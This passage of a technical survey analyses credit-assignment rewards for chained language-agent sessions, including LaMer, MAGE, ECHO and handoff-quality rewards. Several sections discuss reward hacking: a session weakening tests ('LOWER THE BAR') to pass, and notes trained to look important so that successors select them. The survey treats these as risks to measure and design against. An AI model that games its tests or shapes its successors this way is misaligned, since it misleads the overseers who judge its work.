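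The clearest published use of a discount between sessions is LaMer, a method described in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, December 2025). The team, which is not the one behind MEMCON, gave an agent up to three attempts at each task. Every attempt starts from the same initial state, and the trial ends as soon as one succeeds. After a failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next try. In the next attempt, it sees the reflections and, by default, the records of the earlier attempts. If each attempt counts as a session, these reflections and records are the handoff.

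LaMer uses one discount within an attempt, $\gamma_{\text{step}}$, and another between attempts, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$. Numbering the attempts from 1 to $N$, the return for the action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = \underbrace{\sum_{l=t}^{T-1} \gamma_{\text{step}}^{\,l-t}\, r_l^{(n)}}_{\text{this attempt}} + \underbrace{\sum_{m=n+1}^{N} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}}_{\text{later attempts}},$$

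where $g_0^{(m)}$ is attempt $m$'s own discounted reward, counted from its first step. The second sum is the cross-session term with a discount on it. The distance to a later reward depends on the number of attempts in between, however many steps remain in the current one, so the first and last moves of attempt 1 get equal credit for a success in attempt 2. The default $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.6. The model's reflections also get credit, from the reward of the attempt that follows.

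With a success counted as 1 and the discount within attempts ignored, attempt 1 gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds, 0.6 if attempt 2 succeeds, 0.36 if attempt 3 does, and 0 if all three fail. Because the trial stops at the first success, attempt 1 can get credit for a later success only after failing. The agent has no reason to fail attempt 1 on purpose, since 1 is more than 0.6, but it can gain by risking failure in order to learn something useful.

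If $P_k$ is the chance of succeeding within $k$ attempts, attempt 1's average return is

$$P_1 + \gamma_{\text{traj}}(P_2 - P_1) + \gamma_{\text{traj}}^2(P_3 - P_2).$$

This is the chance of succeeding at the first attempt when the discount is 0, and within three attempts when the discount is 1.

### What LaMer gained, and from what

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments: MineSweeper, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), and Webshop (a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description). Both LaMer and its strongest competitor used GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. For each task, LaMer ran eight trials of up to three attempts, and ordinary reinforcement learning ran 24 independent attempts, so that each update used the same number of attempts. LaMer took about twice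 as long to train because the attempts in a trial must run one after another.

The table gives success rates in percent. "With memory" means the ordinary agent could also see its earlier attempts and reflections at test time.

| Environment | Ordinary, first attempt | LaMer, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | Ordinary with memory, within three | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
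| Sokoban | 41.6 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 47.9 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 44.1 | 55.1 | 60.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 74.0 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer beats an ordinary agent without memory by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on Webshop. The paper's abstract reports gains of 11, 14 and 19 points, swapping the MineSweeper and Webshop figures. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary agent that can see its earlier attempts, because an agent without that memory cannot learn from them. This comparison reduces the gains to 8.0 points on Sokoban and 14.0 on MineSweeper, but raises the Webshop gain to 15.1 because memory slightly hurt the ordinary agent there.

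On MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer's agent succeeds less often on its first attempt than the ordinary agent does. By the formula above, it still has the higher return if the discount exceeds about 0.36 on MineSweeper or 0.33 on Webshop, and the training discount of 0.6 is well above both. This pattern would be expected if training had taught the agent to give up some immediate success for later attempts. But when Jiang, Jiang and colleagues repeated the MineSweeper experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, LaMer did better from the first attempt, at 47.7% against 39.1%, so the method does not require this sacrifice.

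The learned behaviour carried over to new tasks. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the team left two kinds of chore out of training. LaMer's agent succeeded on 81.0% of the first kind and 50.2% of the second, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for the ordinary agent.

#### The best discount varied

The team also trained agents with five discounts between 0.3 and 0.9. A value around 0.6 gave the best success rate within three attempts on Sokoban and Webshop, while about 0.9 worked better on MineSweeper. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that longer-range credit helps with the strategic exploration that MineSweeper requires. A failed game shows where a mine is, and the next attempt uses the same board. But hidden information can't be the whole explanation, because Webshop also hides information and the lower value worked better there.

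The Sokoban and Webshop results are slightly surprising. With a discount of 1, attempt 1's return is the same measure used to compare the agents, so if training worked perfectly, values near 1 should have performed best in every environment. A lower discount probably helped by reducing noise, in which case it made learning easier but didn't reflect what the developers want. The best discount for a chain of software sessions could be quite different, and these experiments give little help in guessing it.

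None of the five values was zero, so the ablation doesn't show what credit between attempts adds. LaMer's agent also practised reading reflections and earlier attempts during training, while the ordinary agent did not. That practice could explain part of the gain even without any credit for later success.

In another ablation, which changed the handoff, agents that saw only the reflections succeeded on 56.4% of Sokoban tasks, 80.5% of MineSweeper tasks and 92.8% of Webshop tasks. Agents that saw only the records of earlier attempts managed 34.8%, 69.5% and 89.3%. Reflections alone also beat the default of providing both, by 0.5 to 6.1 points. This is encouraging for sessions that start with a cleared context, since a short note worked better than the full history. The result contrasts with the preliminary trial by Wu and colleagues, in which rewarding summaries hurt performance. However,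 LaMer was never trained with the reflections left out of the update, so rewarding them may have contributed little.

### Rewarding improvement over the previous attempt

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, kept LaMer's three attempts and its default discount but changed the reward. Each attempt earns its score minus the score of the attempt before it,

$$D_n = R_n - R_{n-1}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

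With two attempts and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the return for attempt 1 is

$$G_1 = D_1 + D_2 = R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) = R_2.$$

Attempt 1's own score cancels out of its return, leaving only attempt 2's score. Attempt 1 therefore gets the full reward if it fails and attempt 2 succeeds, but nothing if it succeeds and attempt 2 fails. Attempt 2's return is $R_2 - R_1$, where $R_1$ acts as a baseline because it is fixed before attempt 2 begins. On average, both attempts receive the same update as they would from broadcasting attempt 2's score to both.

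With a discount, the earlier scores cancel only partly. The return becomes $(1-\gamma)R_1 + \gamma R_2$, so at $\gamma = 0.6$ attempt 1 receives 40% of its own score and 60% of its successor's. With three attempts and each improvement counted once, the weights on the three scores are 0.4, 0.24 and 0.36. Yang and colleagues say their training gives the agent no incentive to score in the first two attempts, but strictly that is true only without the discount they used.

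The improvement reward still shifts weight toward the last attempt. If every trial runs all three attempts, attempt 1's return under plain scores weights them by 1, 0.6 and 0.36, so the last attempt has 18% of the total weight. Under the improvement reward, it has 36%.

#### A return that counts the third attempt twice

The return printed in *MAGE* differs from LaMer's in one respect. LaMer adds each later attempt's own reward. *MAGE* adds each later attempt's full return, which already includes the attempts after it. With three attempts and no discount within them, this gives

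$$G_1 = D_1 + \gamma D_2 + 2\gamma^2 D_3.$$

Attempt 1's return counts the third attempt's improvement twice, once directly and once through attempt 2's return. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.6, the weights on the three scores become 0.4, −0.12 and 0.72, so for a given result in attempt 3, attempt 1's return would be lower if attempt 2 succeeded. The problem grows in longer trials, because an improvement $d$ attempts later would have a weight of $2^{d-1}\gamma^d$, which increases with $d$ at this discount.

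This may be a misprint, because the paper's overall objective counts each improvement once, so the sum reduces to the final score. Yang and colleagues also built their code on LaMer's.

#### Evidence for and against improvement rewards

On their final attempt, MAGE's agents succeeded on 100% of Webshop tasks, 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 77.3% of Sokoban tasks, and won 67.2% of their tic-tac-toe games against a search program. Their first attempts were often weak, with a success rate of 40.6% on Sokoban. Yang and colleagues trained the agent for the board and card games against a pool of opponents with fixed strategies. It learned to adapt to these opponents but, unlike in opponent shaping, could not change how they learned.

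MAGE beat LaMer in all five environments, but the comparison needs care. In the same table, LaMer does worse than ordinary GiGPO in three of them, including Webshop (70.3% against 79.7%). LaMer's own paper reports the opposite order on Webshop, with 89.1% for LaMer and 75.2% for GiGPO. The two papers started from the same model but used different settings, and they may have measured success slightly differently. The contrast still suggests that these results depend heavily on the set-up.

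MAGE's ablation is more useful for credit assignment because it includes a version with per-session grading, which rewards each attempt only for its own score and keeps everything else the same. Agents trained this way still improved from one attempt to the next, so some adaptation needs no credit from later attempts. Their average success was lower than that of agents trained on the improvement reward. The LaMer-style sum of scores nearly matched the improvement reward on ALFWorld, at 89.8%, but on Webshop its agents gained only about 0.8 points across attempts. Extending credit to later attempts therefore seems to help, but how the reward divides that credit among them can matter as much.

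An obvious objection to improvement rewards is that an agent that was right and stays right earns nothing. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), which trains agents to revise their answers after seeing another agent's, raises it and averages the improvement with the new score:

$$r^{(t)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s^{(t)} - s^{(t-1)}) + s^{(t)}\right] = s^{(t)} - \tfrac{1}{2}s^{(t-1)}.$$

If each round's actions get credit only for that round, this blend has the same average update as the improvement alone, because the earlier score is again a baseline. The remaining concern is noise. Suppose two second-round attempts both succeed, one after a failure and one after a success. Their improvements are 1 and 0, so comparing them in one group would give the attempt that followed a success a negative advantage for equally good work. The blend makes a more basic difference when credit crosses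 rounds. The rewards over two rounds then sum to $\tfrac{1}{2}s^{(1)} + s^{(2)}$, minus a constant, so the first round keeps half of its own score instead of losing all of it, as it would with the improvement alone.

*Seeing is Improving* (2026) compared two reward schemes for training models to refine the layout of text in images over several rounds. The first rewarded first-round quality and improvement over the best earlier round, and controlled when the model stopped. The second rewarded only the outcome, and did better on every measure of self-improvement. Under the first scheme, the gap between early and late rounds widened quickly and then levelled off, probably because the scheme had held back learning in the first round. Because that scheme had several parts, the result does not show that the improvement term made it less effective. The result does fit the algebra, in which a plain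 improvement reward without a discount amounts to rewarding the final result.

### Starting over and carrying on

LaMer, MAGE and several related methods train agents on repeated attempts at the same task. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) formalizes this setup. Each episode resets the environment without changing its rules or rewards, and the agent keeps the full record of earlier episodes. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) likewise has an agent search again with access to its earlier attempts and reflections.

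The reset removes most of the risks of chained software sessions. An attempt can inform its successor, but it cannot change the work the successor inherits or the test that decides its reward. LOWER THE BAR is therefore not available in Sokoban. A reflection could still misstate the goal, though the successor also sees the original task. Failure also does little harm, since hitting a mine loses only one game and the next begins with a clean board. By contrast, a coding session that experiments with a risky database migration may leave damage for its successor to repair.

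In LaMer, a successful first attempt ends the trial, so only failed attempts can earn credit from later ones. When sessions continue unfinished work, however, a successor usually benefits from its predecessor's success, because it builds on the predecessor's code.

Improvement rewards also need a different measure when a later session continues the work. In the three-option example, the two checks cover different parts of the program, so subtracting one score from the other does not measure improvement. Subtracting them anyway would give session 1 a return of $(1-\gamma)R_1 + \gamma R_2$. The thresholds would fall from 1/3 to 1/4 for DOCUMENT and from 1/6 to 1/7 for LOWER THE BAR, only because session 1's own part would count for less.

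A better measure scores the whole workspace each time. *Tev* (2026) does this within a single rollout, rewarding each step for the change in a progress score $\Phi$ that depends only on the workspace. The changes add up to the final score, which *Tev* multiplies by 0.25 and adds to a reward of 1 for passing. Two rollouts that reach the same workspace through different steps therefore earn the same total.

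The same idea would work across sessions. If session 1 raises progress from 0 to 0.4 and its successor raises it to 0.7, their rewards are 0.4 and 0.3. If session 1 also gets full credit for its successor's reward, its return is 0.7. Session 1's own score cancels out of that sum, as in MAGE, but the final 0.7 still includes whatever survives of its work. In repeated attempts, the scores belong to separate runs, so the cancellation discards a real success. However, the workspace score is only as reliable as its tests. If session 1 can weaken them, one edit can raise its own progress score and every later one.

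## Deciding which earlier notes and actions earned the reward

Discounts and improvement rewards control how much credit an earlier session gets for a later result, but they don't identify which of its notes or actions earned that credit. If session 1 ran forty commands and wrote one useful note, the number of rollouts training needs to distinguish the note's effect from the commands' depends on how large the note's effect is.

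### How faint an effect training can find

Suppose a habit such as listing failed approaches raises the chance of final success by $\Delta$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})}{\Delta^2}$$

rollouts with the habit and the same number without it, where $\bar{p}$ is the average success rate. If the habit raises success from 0.3 to 0.6, $n$ is about 43. If it raises success by 0.03 around the same average of 0.45, $n$ is about 4,300. An effect one tenth the size takes a hundred times as many rollouts.

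The same arithmetic applies to training updates. Each rollout moves the habit's score slightly in the right direction on average, but also adds a larger random movement. Over $N$ rollouts, the average movements add up in proportion to $N$ and the random ones only in proportion to $\sqrt{N}$. If half the rollouts show the habit, it takes 86 rollouts in the first case and about 8,600 in the second for the accumulated push to stand out from the noise as clearly as in the developer's test.

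By this measure, 100,000 rollouts are enough to find a common habit that raises the success rate by about 0.9 percentage points. Published experiments can be much smaller. The method in *ECHO* trains on 747 questions with eight rollouts each, so one pass gives about 6,000 rollouts, enough to find an effect of about 3.6 points. Rare habits take more rollouts to find. A habit that appears in only 1% of rollouts takes about 218,000 rollouts to find if its effect is 3 points, but only about 2,200 if its effect is 30 points.

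Training therefore picks up behaviours with large effects early, even when they are rare. Weakening a test can have a very large effect on the score, so training on chain reward should pick it up much sooner than a small improvement in how the model words its notes. These estimates assume that the behaviour recurs across tasks in a form the model can generalise, so they don't apply to a note that matters in only one repository.

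When a long rollout ends in a single pass or fail, the signal for each action is noisier than in a single-turn task, but Zhang says that no multiplier based on length alone holds in general, because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions' gradients are correlated. This is safer to rely on than an earlier passage in the same survey, where Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times worse in a 100-turn rollout. Zhang also cites some evidence that the problem matters in practice, from a study called RAGEN in which agents trained with one reward per rollout fell into repeating the same safe actions.

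### Memory records that point back to their source

A rolling summary makes credit harder to assign because it merges the findings of many turns into one text. When the run succeeds, the trainer can't tell which searches supplied the facts that mattered. *ECHO*, which researchers at Baidu and two Chinese universities published in June 2026, keeps those findings separate.

After each tool call, the model writes one sentence about the result, and the harness stores it with the turn number and a short version of the action. When the context reaches its limit of 32,000 tokens, the harness shows the model all its records and asks it to choose up to eight older turns that it still needs. The latest three turns stay automatically. The next context starts from the original question and those records. The other records remain in an archive, and the model can choose them at a later rebuild. A rollout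 can rebuild its context up to five times. Each stretch between rebuilds acts as a session, and the chosen records act as the handoff.

The turn numbers then tell the trainer where to send credit. If $A$ is the rollout's GRPO advantage, each token receives

$$\tilde{A} = \mu \cdot \max(A, 0),$$

where $\mu$ is 1 for tokens that qualify and 0 for the rest. Everything the model writes in the last session qualifies. So do the actions from turns whose records appear in the last rebuilt context, and the sentences describing those turns. The model's selections also qualify, at every boundary. A search whose record did not reach the last context gets no credit.

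Taking the maximum of the advantage and zero removes failed rollouts from the update. The developers do this because a record selected in a failed run may have been irrelevant, misleading, or useful but misused. If two of eight rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of zero. This resembles fine-tuning on successful chains, except that it gives more weight to successes on hard questions and trains only on the tokens that qualify.

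ECHO traces credit only through the last rebuild, which its developers call an approximation. The turn that produced a record gets no credit if the record dropped out before the last rebuild, even if that record led the agent to a decisive document. The developers plan to extend the trace to earlier rebuilds.

They compared the method with SUPO's rolling summaries and ordinary GRPO on BrowseComp-Plus, using two open models.

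| Method | Accuracy with Qwen3-32B | Accuracy with Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| SUPO | 36.1% | 13.3% |
| ECHO | 43.4% | 35.0% |

With the first model, the agent also needed fewer tool-use turns per rollout than SUPO's, 45.3 against 62.5. But the test has only 83 questions. The lead over SUPO is six questions, slightly less than its standard error of about 7.6 points if the two results are independent. The lead over GRPO is twelve questions, about twice its standard error.

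The gap is much larger with the second model. SUPO improved at first, then took more and more turns, and its score fell to 13.3% by training step 50. This shows that SUPO can fail this way, but not how often. Lu and colleagues reached 53.0% with SUPO on the same benchmark under different settings, so the baseline's score depends on the set-up.

The best evidence for tracing credit comes from an ablation on tests the agents had not trained for, covering question answering, coding and information seeking. The full method averaged 40.2% over nine scores. Without traced credit, all nine scores fell, and the average dropped to 35.6%. The largest drop, from 36.1% to 22.7%, came when the agent had to answer sixteen questions in one run. SUPO, which uses rolling summaries, averaged 34.8%. Keeping separate records with a broadcast reward therefore gained only 0.8 points over SUPO, and traced credit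 added the other 4.6.

But the ablation appears to have restored the negative advantages as well as the excluded tokens, so some or all of the 4.6 points could have come from ignoring failed runs. To find out, the developers would need to train a version that ignores failures but credits every token in a success.

### A reward for being selected

A flaw in tracing credit through selection is that a record the model selects in a successful run gets credit whether or not it contributed to the success. Ordinary chain reward strengthens wording that makes success more likely, but for memory records, ECHO strengthens wording that makes the record more likely to be both selected and part of a successful run. A model can increase that combined chance just by making a record look more important.

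Suppose the model can phrase the same finding plainly or emphatically, and the run succeeds 45% of the time either way. The model later selects the plain version 40% of the time and the emphatic one 80% of the time. Under broadcasting, the positive updates from successes and the negative updates from failures cancel, so training favours neither version. Under traced credit, failures contribute nothing, and the emphatic version earns credit twice as often. For a model that starts by using each version half the time, this creates as strong a push toward emphasis as broadcasting would if emphasis raised the success rate by ten percentage points.

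The combination of ignoring failures and crediting only selected records creates a reward for selection itself. If the trainer kept negative advantages but credited only selected records, successes and failures would still cancel in this example. If it ignored failures but credited every record, both versions would earn the same credit.

The limit of eight older records discourages exaggeration somewhat, because a useless record can push out a useful one and make the run fail. This only helps when the model has more useful records than places. *ECHO* reports no test for exaggerated records. One could check by having an untrained copy of the model choose among records written before and after training. If it chose the later ones more often without succeeding more often, training would probably have taught the writer to attract attention. That would be a mild form of successor-shaping, caused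 by the credit rule rather than the demands of the task.

### Restarting successors from the same handoff

A record of what happened can also mislead a trainer about what caused the result. After reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues' agent reset its context an average of 0.28 times in failed runs and 0.12 times in successful ones. Zhu and colleagues think it more likely that runs already going badly fill the context with clutter, which prompts a reset, than that the resets cause the failures.

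Zhang proves that text logs can leave even the direction of an effect unknown, and the proof translates easily to handoffs. Suppose half of all repositories have a hidden fault, session 1 writes a long note when there is a fault and a short one when there isn't, and every successor passes. Two opposite effects could produce these same logs. In the first case, successors facing the fault needed the long note, while the others would have passed with either. Giving every successor a long note would then produce a success rate 50 points higher than giving every successor a short one. In the second case, successors facing the fault would have passed with either note, but a long note would have distracted the others into failing, so long notes would lower the success rate by 50 points.

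The way to find out is to run the alternative. The trainer saves the full state at the end of session 1 and starts $K$ successors from its handoff. It then starts $K$ more from the same state, but with a different handoff or none. The estimated effect is the difference between the two averages,

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k^{\text{handoff}} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k^{\text{alternative}}.$$

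Zhang shows that this kind of comparison is unbiased if both groups start from the same restored state and continue under the same conditions, including the same model, time limit and grader.

A session boundary is a good place to restart a run because a successor with a cleared context has no earlier internal state to restore. In the middle of a session, feeding the text back into the model may not restore its internal state exactly, and Zhang warns that the mismatch can add noise. Even at a boundary, the trainer has to restore databases, running programs and anything else the successor can reach outside the repository. Zhang recommends repeating identical restarts to measure how much the results vary when nothing is changed.

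What the estimate measures depends on what the handoff is compared with. Comparing it with no handoff measures the value of leaving anything at all, while comparing it with another note from the same session measures the value of the wording and content. Swapping only one part of the handoff can show more precisely where the effect comes from. In the three-option example, successors of LOWER THE BAR pass 90% of the time. With the same notes but the original tests, they would pass 30% of the time, so the edit to the tests must have earned the extra reward.

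Restarts cannot correct a weak grader. In the example, a less noisy estimate would only make training find LOWER THE BAR sooner.

Smaller effects need more precise estimates, which take more successor runs. By the earlier standard, measuring one handoff's effect takes 86 runs if the effect is 0.3 and about 8,600 if it is 0.03. At 100,000 tokens per run, that is 8.6 million or 860 million tokens.

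Training can use much rougher estimates, because their errors average out over many handoffs. In the three-option example, with both sessions costing the same and the successor's check as the reward, the best number of successors per handoff is two or three. This brings the update to session 1 to a given precision for about 14% less than using one successor. Using eight costs about 12% more than using one, because the money would have been better spent on new handoffs. The best number rises to about eight if session 1 costs ten times as much as its successor. If nine more sessions follow session 1, restarts save no money, and the developer should run more complete chains instead. This calculation ignores the benefit of using the extra successors as training data for continuing from a handoff, as in Wu and colleagues' method.

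Zhang's survey includes two 2026 methods of this kind. Memory-R2 groups new rollouts around matched memory states. CRAFT makes local comparisons among related rollouts that the trainer has already collected, which should reduce the compute needed.

### Estimating credit in hindsight

Another approach avoids restarts by looking back over a finished rollout and using a language model's own probabilities to estimate which actions mattered. Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, have the model score each of its actions twice. The first score, $p$, measures how likely the action was in its original context. The second, $p^H$, measures how likely it would have been if the context had also contained the final outcome. Their ratio,

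$$u = \frac{p^H}{p},$$

is above 1 if the action looks more plausible once the model knows how the task ended. Dividing by the original score matters because a routine action would look plausible in any case.

The trainer divides each ratio by the rollout's average, limits extreme values, and multiplies the result by the discounted reward. It then compares actions taken from matching observed states in different rollouts and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage. The method needs an extra scoring pass but no new rollouts.

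With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 96.35% of ALFWorld tasks and 79.43% of WebShop tasks. These results are 5.47 and 5.60 points above GiGPO, and 9.35 and 10.93 points above HCAPO, an earlier hindsight method. The figures for the other methods come from published work, so differences in set-up could explain part of the gap. GraphGPO, which assigns credit using a graph of the states that rollouts visit, came within 0.78 points on WebShop.

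Chakrabarti and Indurthi say that their weights measure relevance, not causal contribution. An action can look more plausible after a success because it often accompanies success. An edit that weakened the tests might also look more plausible once the context shows that the tests passed, and hindsight scoring would then give it extra credit. If a run earns zero reward, multiplying that reward by the ratio still gives zero, so hindsight scoring cannot credit a good note in a chain that later failed.

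Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, can credit useful actions in failed runs. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model measures how predictable the correct answer has become. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. It shrinks as the answer becomes easier to predict. The basic credit for the next call is

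$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

A call that halves the remaining gap earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69. One that adds nothing earns zero, and one that makes the answer less predictable earns a negative amount. As with *Tev*'s progress scores, the total depends only on the endpoints, so redundant searches don't increase it.

A search may help only when the agent later opens one of the results. Tao and colleagues therefore also give each call a share of the progress made by the next few calls, though this loses the exact protection against padding. They then add the ordinary outcome advantage.

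The method raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 7.2% to 35.6% with a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 8.4% to 42.6% with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both baselines are the untrained models, so the gains include the full effect of reinforcement learning, not only that of finer credit assignment.

This measure would need some changes to work for notes. A note that restates a search result barely makes the answer more predictable while the result is still in the context. The note becomes useful after the reset, when the result is gone, so the trainer would have to compare how predictable the answer is after the reset with and without the note. This amounts to scoring the handoff. The method also needs a known correct answer, which search questions have but most software tasks do not.

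### What researchers still count as unsolved

Zhang lists credit for useful messages between agents as an open question, because current methods credit actions on the task but not communication. The question also applies to a handoff, which is a message to a successor. Zhang also notes that most methods cannot distinguish a bad decision from a sensible one made with missing information, or from worthwhile exploration. A session that rules out an approach and records the failure may have done what the next session needed, even though its own work looks unsuccessful.

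Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that broadcasting fits poorly with CORAL's purpose, because it gives productive groundwork and failed detours the same reward. They doubt that discounting earlier sessions would help, since later sessions often depend on facts found in them. They think a principled way to judge a single session's contribution is missing, and suggest training a reward model on final outcomes or weighting each session by how heavily later sessions use the facts it saved.

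ECHO is close to the second suggestion, and it measures use by selection. But heavy use is weak evidence that a note is good. When Zhu and colleagues altered a plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the false plan to the end. A rule that rewarded use alone would have credited that plan, along with the false facts that the agent trusted after a reset. Also requiring the run to succeed removes many such cases, but notes that had no effect on the outcome still get credit.

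Zhu and colleagues also propose attaching a pointer to each saved fact so that a successor can find the evidence and check it again. The turn numbers in ECHO's records could serve as these pointers, although ECHO uses them to rebuild contexts and assign credit.

### Credit kept in the memory store

Some systems assign credit to earlier steps without changing the model's weights. *From Memory to Skills* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's steps and works backward from the final feedback to give each one a value. It turns high-value steps into reusable procedures, and keeps a procedure if the steps linked to it have higher values than other steps. The paper calls this difference a heuristic, not an estimate of cause. The agent solved 53.85% of software-engineering tasks with the system and 38.46% without it. These percentages fit a test of 26 tasks, in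 which case the gap would be only four tasks.

*Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores a numerical credit for its actions across repeated attempts at games and simulated tasks. An action gets less credit if it leads only to a score that the agent has already reached several times. The agent had the best or tied-for-best average score over the last four attempts in 31 of 33 settings.

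Because the weights are fixed, no gradient depends on the later result, so Carlsmith's concept of the incentivized episode does not apply to these systems. The result still influences which records future sessions retrieve, and a misleading record can become as likely to be retrieved as a useful one if both raise the score. Developers can read the stored records and delete a bad one, which is much easier than finding and removing a habit from a model's weights.

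## Rewarding the handoff itself

A trainer who wants better notes does not have to wait for the successor's result and trace it back through the chain. The trainer can score the handoff as soon as session 1 ends and add the score to session 1's own reward:

$$G_1 = R_1 + wH,$$

where $H$ is the score and $w$ is its weight. This is a *handoff-quality reward*, and it can make notes worth writing even under per-session grading. What it strengthens depends on what $H$ measures, which varies a great deal between published methods. None of the methods below gives such a reward to an agent that can also edit its successor's code, so their results mostly concern the text of the handoff.

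### Scoring what the note preserves

One test of a summary is whether a reader could use it to recover what the agent is about to forget. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, turned this test into a reward for a 2-billion-parameter model that writes summaries for other agents. The trainer cuts the expiring history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them. A frozen model tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the remaining context, and a judge model compares each attempt with the original. The reward for a summary $S$ is

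$$H(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i \in \Omega}(r_i + p_i) - \lambda \frac{|S|}{L_{\max}},$$

where $\Omega$ is the set of hidden blocks, $r_i$ is the share of block $i$ that the reconstruction recovers, and $p_i$ is the share of the reconstruction that the original supports. The last term charges for length, up to a limit of $L_{\max}$. Suppose the reconstructions recover 60% of the hidden content, 80% of what they contain is correct, and the summary uses half its allowance. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best value in the team's tests, the reward is $0.6 + 0.8 - 0.05 = 1.35$.

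On SWE-bench Verified, an agent using these summaries solved 59% of tasks, compared with 51% using summaries from the same small model before training and 56% using summaries it wrote itself. With its full history, the agent solved 63% but cost about four times as much. The trained summariser also beat self-written summaries with four other agents, by 3 to 8 points. Working with several agents is an advantage of leaving the successor out of training, since chain reward can fit the notes to one particular successor.

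The drawback is that reconstruction weights all the history equally, so a page of irrelevant search results can count for more than the one error message the successor needs. An accurate record of a wrong conclusion also scores well, because the test compares the note with the history, not the facts. If a trainer gave this reward to an agent that also did the work, the agent could raise its score by working in a repetitive way that is easy to reconstruct.

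Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, instead reward a summary for information about a chosen target. In one experiment, a model reads a scientific paper in chunks of 500 tokens and rewrites a summary of at most 500 tokens after each chunk. A frozen model then answers five multiple-choice questions from the last summary alone. The target $Y$ is the answers, and a scoring model $q$ measures how much the summary $z$ helps to predict them:

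$$r_{\text{info}} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_i \left[\log q(Y_i \mid Y_{<i}, z) - \log q(Y_i \mid Y_{<i}, z_{\text{null}})\right],$$

where $z_{\text{null}}$ is a placeholder for a missing summary. A summary that doubles the probability of every token in the target earns $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

A model could inflate this score by inventing plausible text that points toward the answer. Jeong and colleagues therefore add a grounding score, which measures how much more likely the summary's words become when the scoring model is given the previous summary and the new chunk. This context doesn't make an invented claim more likely, so the claim adds nothing to the reward or lowers it. Both scores supplement the task reward early in training and fade to zero around the midpoint.

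The table gives results on 338 new papers. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses a third of a point, and declining to answer scores 0, so random guessing averages zero.

| Training of the summariser | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the best-scoring of eight summaries at each step | 29.1 |
| Summary scores only | 50.3 |
| Task reward and information score, no grounding score | 51.5 |
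| Task reward only | 54.4 |
| Task reward and both scores, never faded | 57.1 |
| Task reward and both scores, faded mid-training | 66.4 |

The summary scores helped a great deal, but only when combined with the task reward. Training on the summary scores alone produced summaries with more supported claims than the complete method did (an average of 63.4 versus 54.0), but those summaries led to a much lower score on the questions.

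Picking the summary with the best immediate score at each step performed slightly worse than no training. Jeong and colleagues conclude that this greedy method cannot plan how to use limited space over many chunks. In their reinforcement learning runs, each summary also gets discounted credit for the scores and task reward that come after it. That credit probably explains part of the difference in performance, although the greedy version also used a different training algorithm.

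### A judge's rating, and a bonus for any summary

A simpler method is to have a language model rate the note. In *MemReader*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to manage an assistant's long-term memory. At each turn, the model can write a memory, search old ones, hold incomplete information for later, or ignore what the user said. When it writes a memory, a judge compares the text with a reference version and gives three scores between 0 and 1, for correctness, completeness and the absence of invented content. The judge's reward is a weighted average of these scores. The total reward also includes terms for valid formatting, choosing the same actions as a reference, and brevity.

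Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the model's score from 77.3% to 81.4% on LOCOMO and from 80.0% to 83.0% on LongMemEval, two tests of memory over long conversations. These gains come from all four terms together. On a third test, HaluMem, the share of correct memory updates rose from 90.8% to 94.6%, but the share of questions that an assistant answered correctly from those memories rose only from 56.3% to 57.0%. An existing system called MemOS captured 74% of the relevant facts, compared with 97% for the trained model, yet its memories led to correct answers on 67.2% of questions. Kang and colleagues suggest that retrieval and the answering model may account for this. Memories that match a reference closely therefore do not guarantee that an assistant using them will answer more questions correctly.

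Training a summariser on a judge's ratings without a reference seems to work less well than training it on reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues trained a second copy of their summariser on a judge's direct rating of each summary, with the same data and training budget. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 54% of tasks with this copy's summaries, compared with 59% with those from the reconstruction-trained model. On LongMemEval, the judge-trained model scored 0.36, below both the reconstruction-trained model (0.47) and the untrained one (0.43). It did much better on questions about updated facts but much worse on questions that combine several conversations, so the judge may have given higher ratings to summaries that kept only the latest information.

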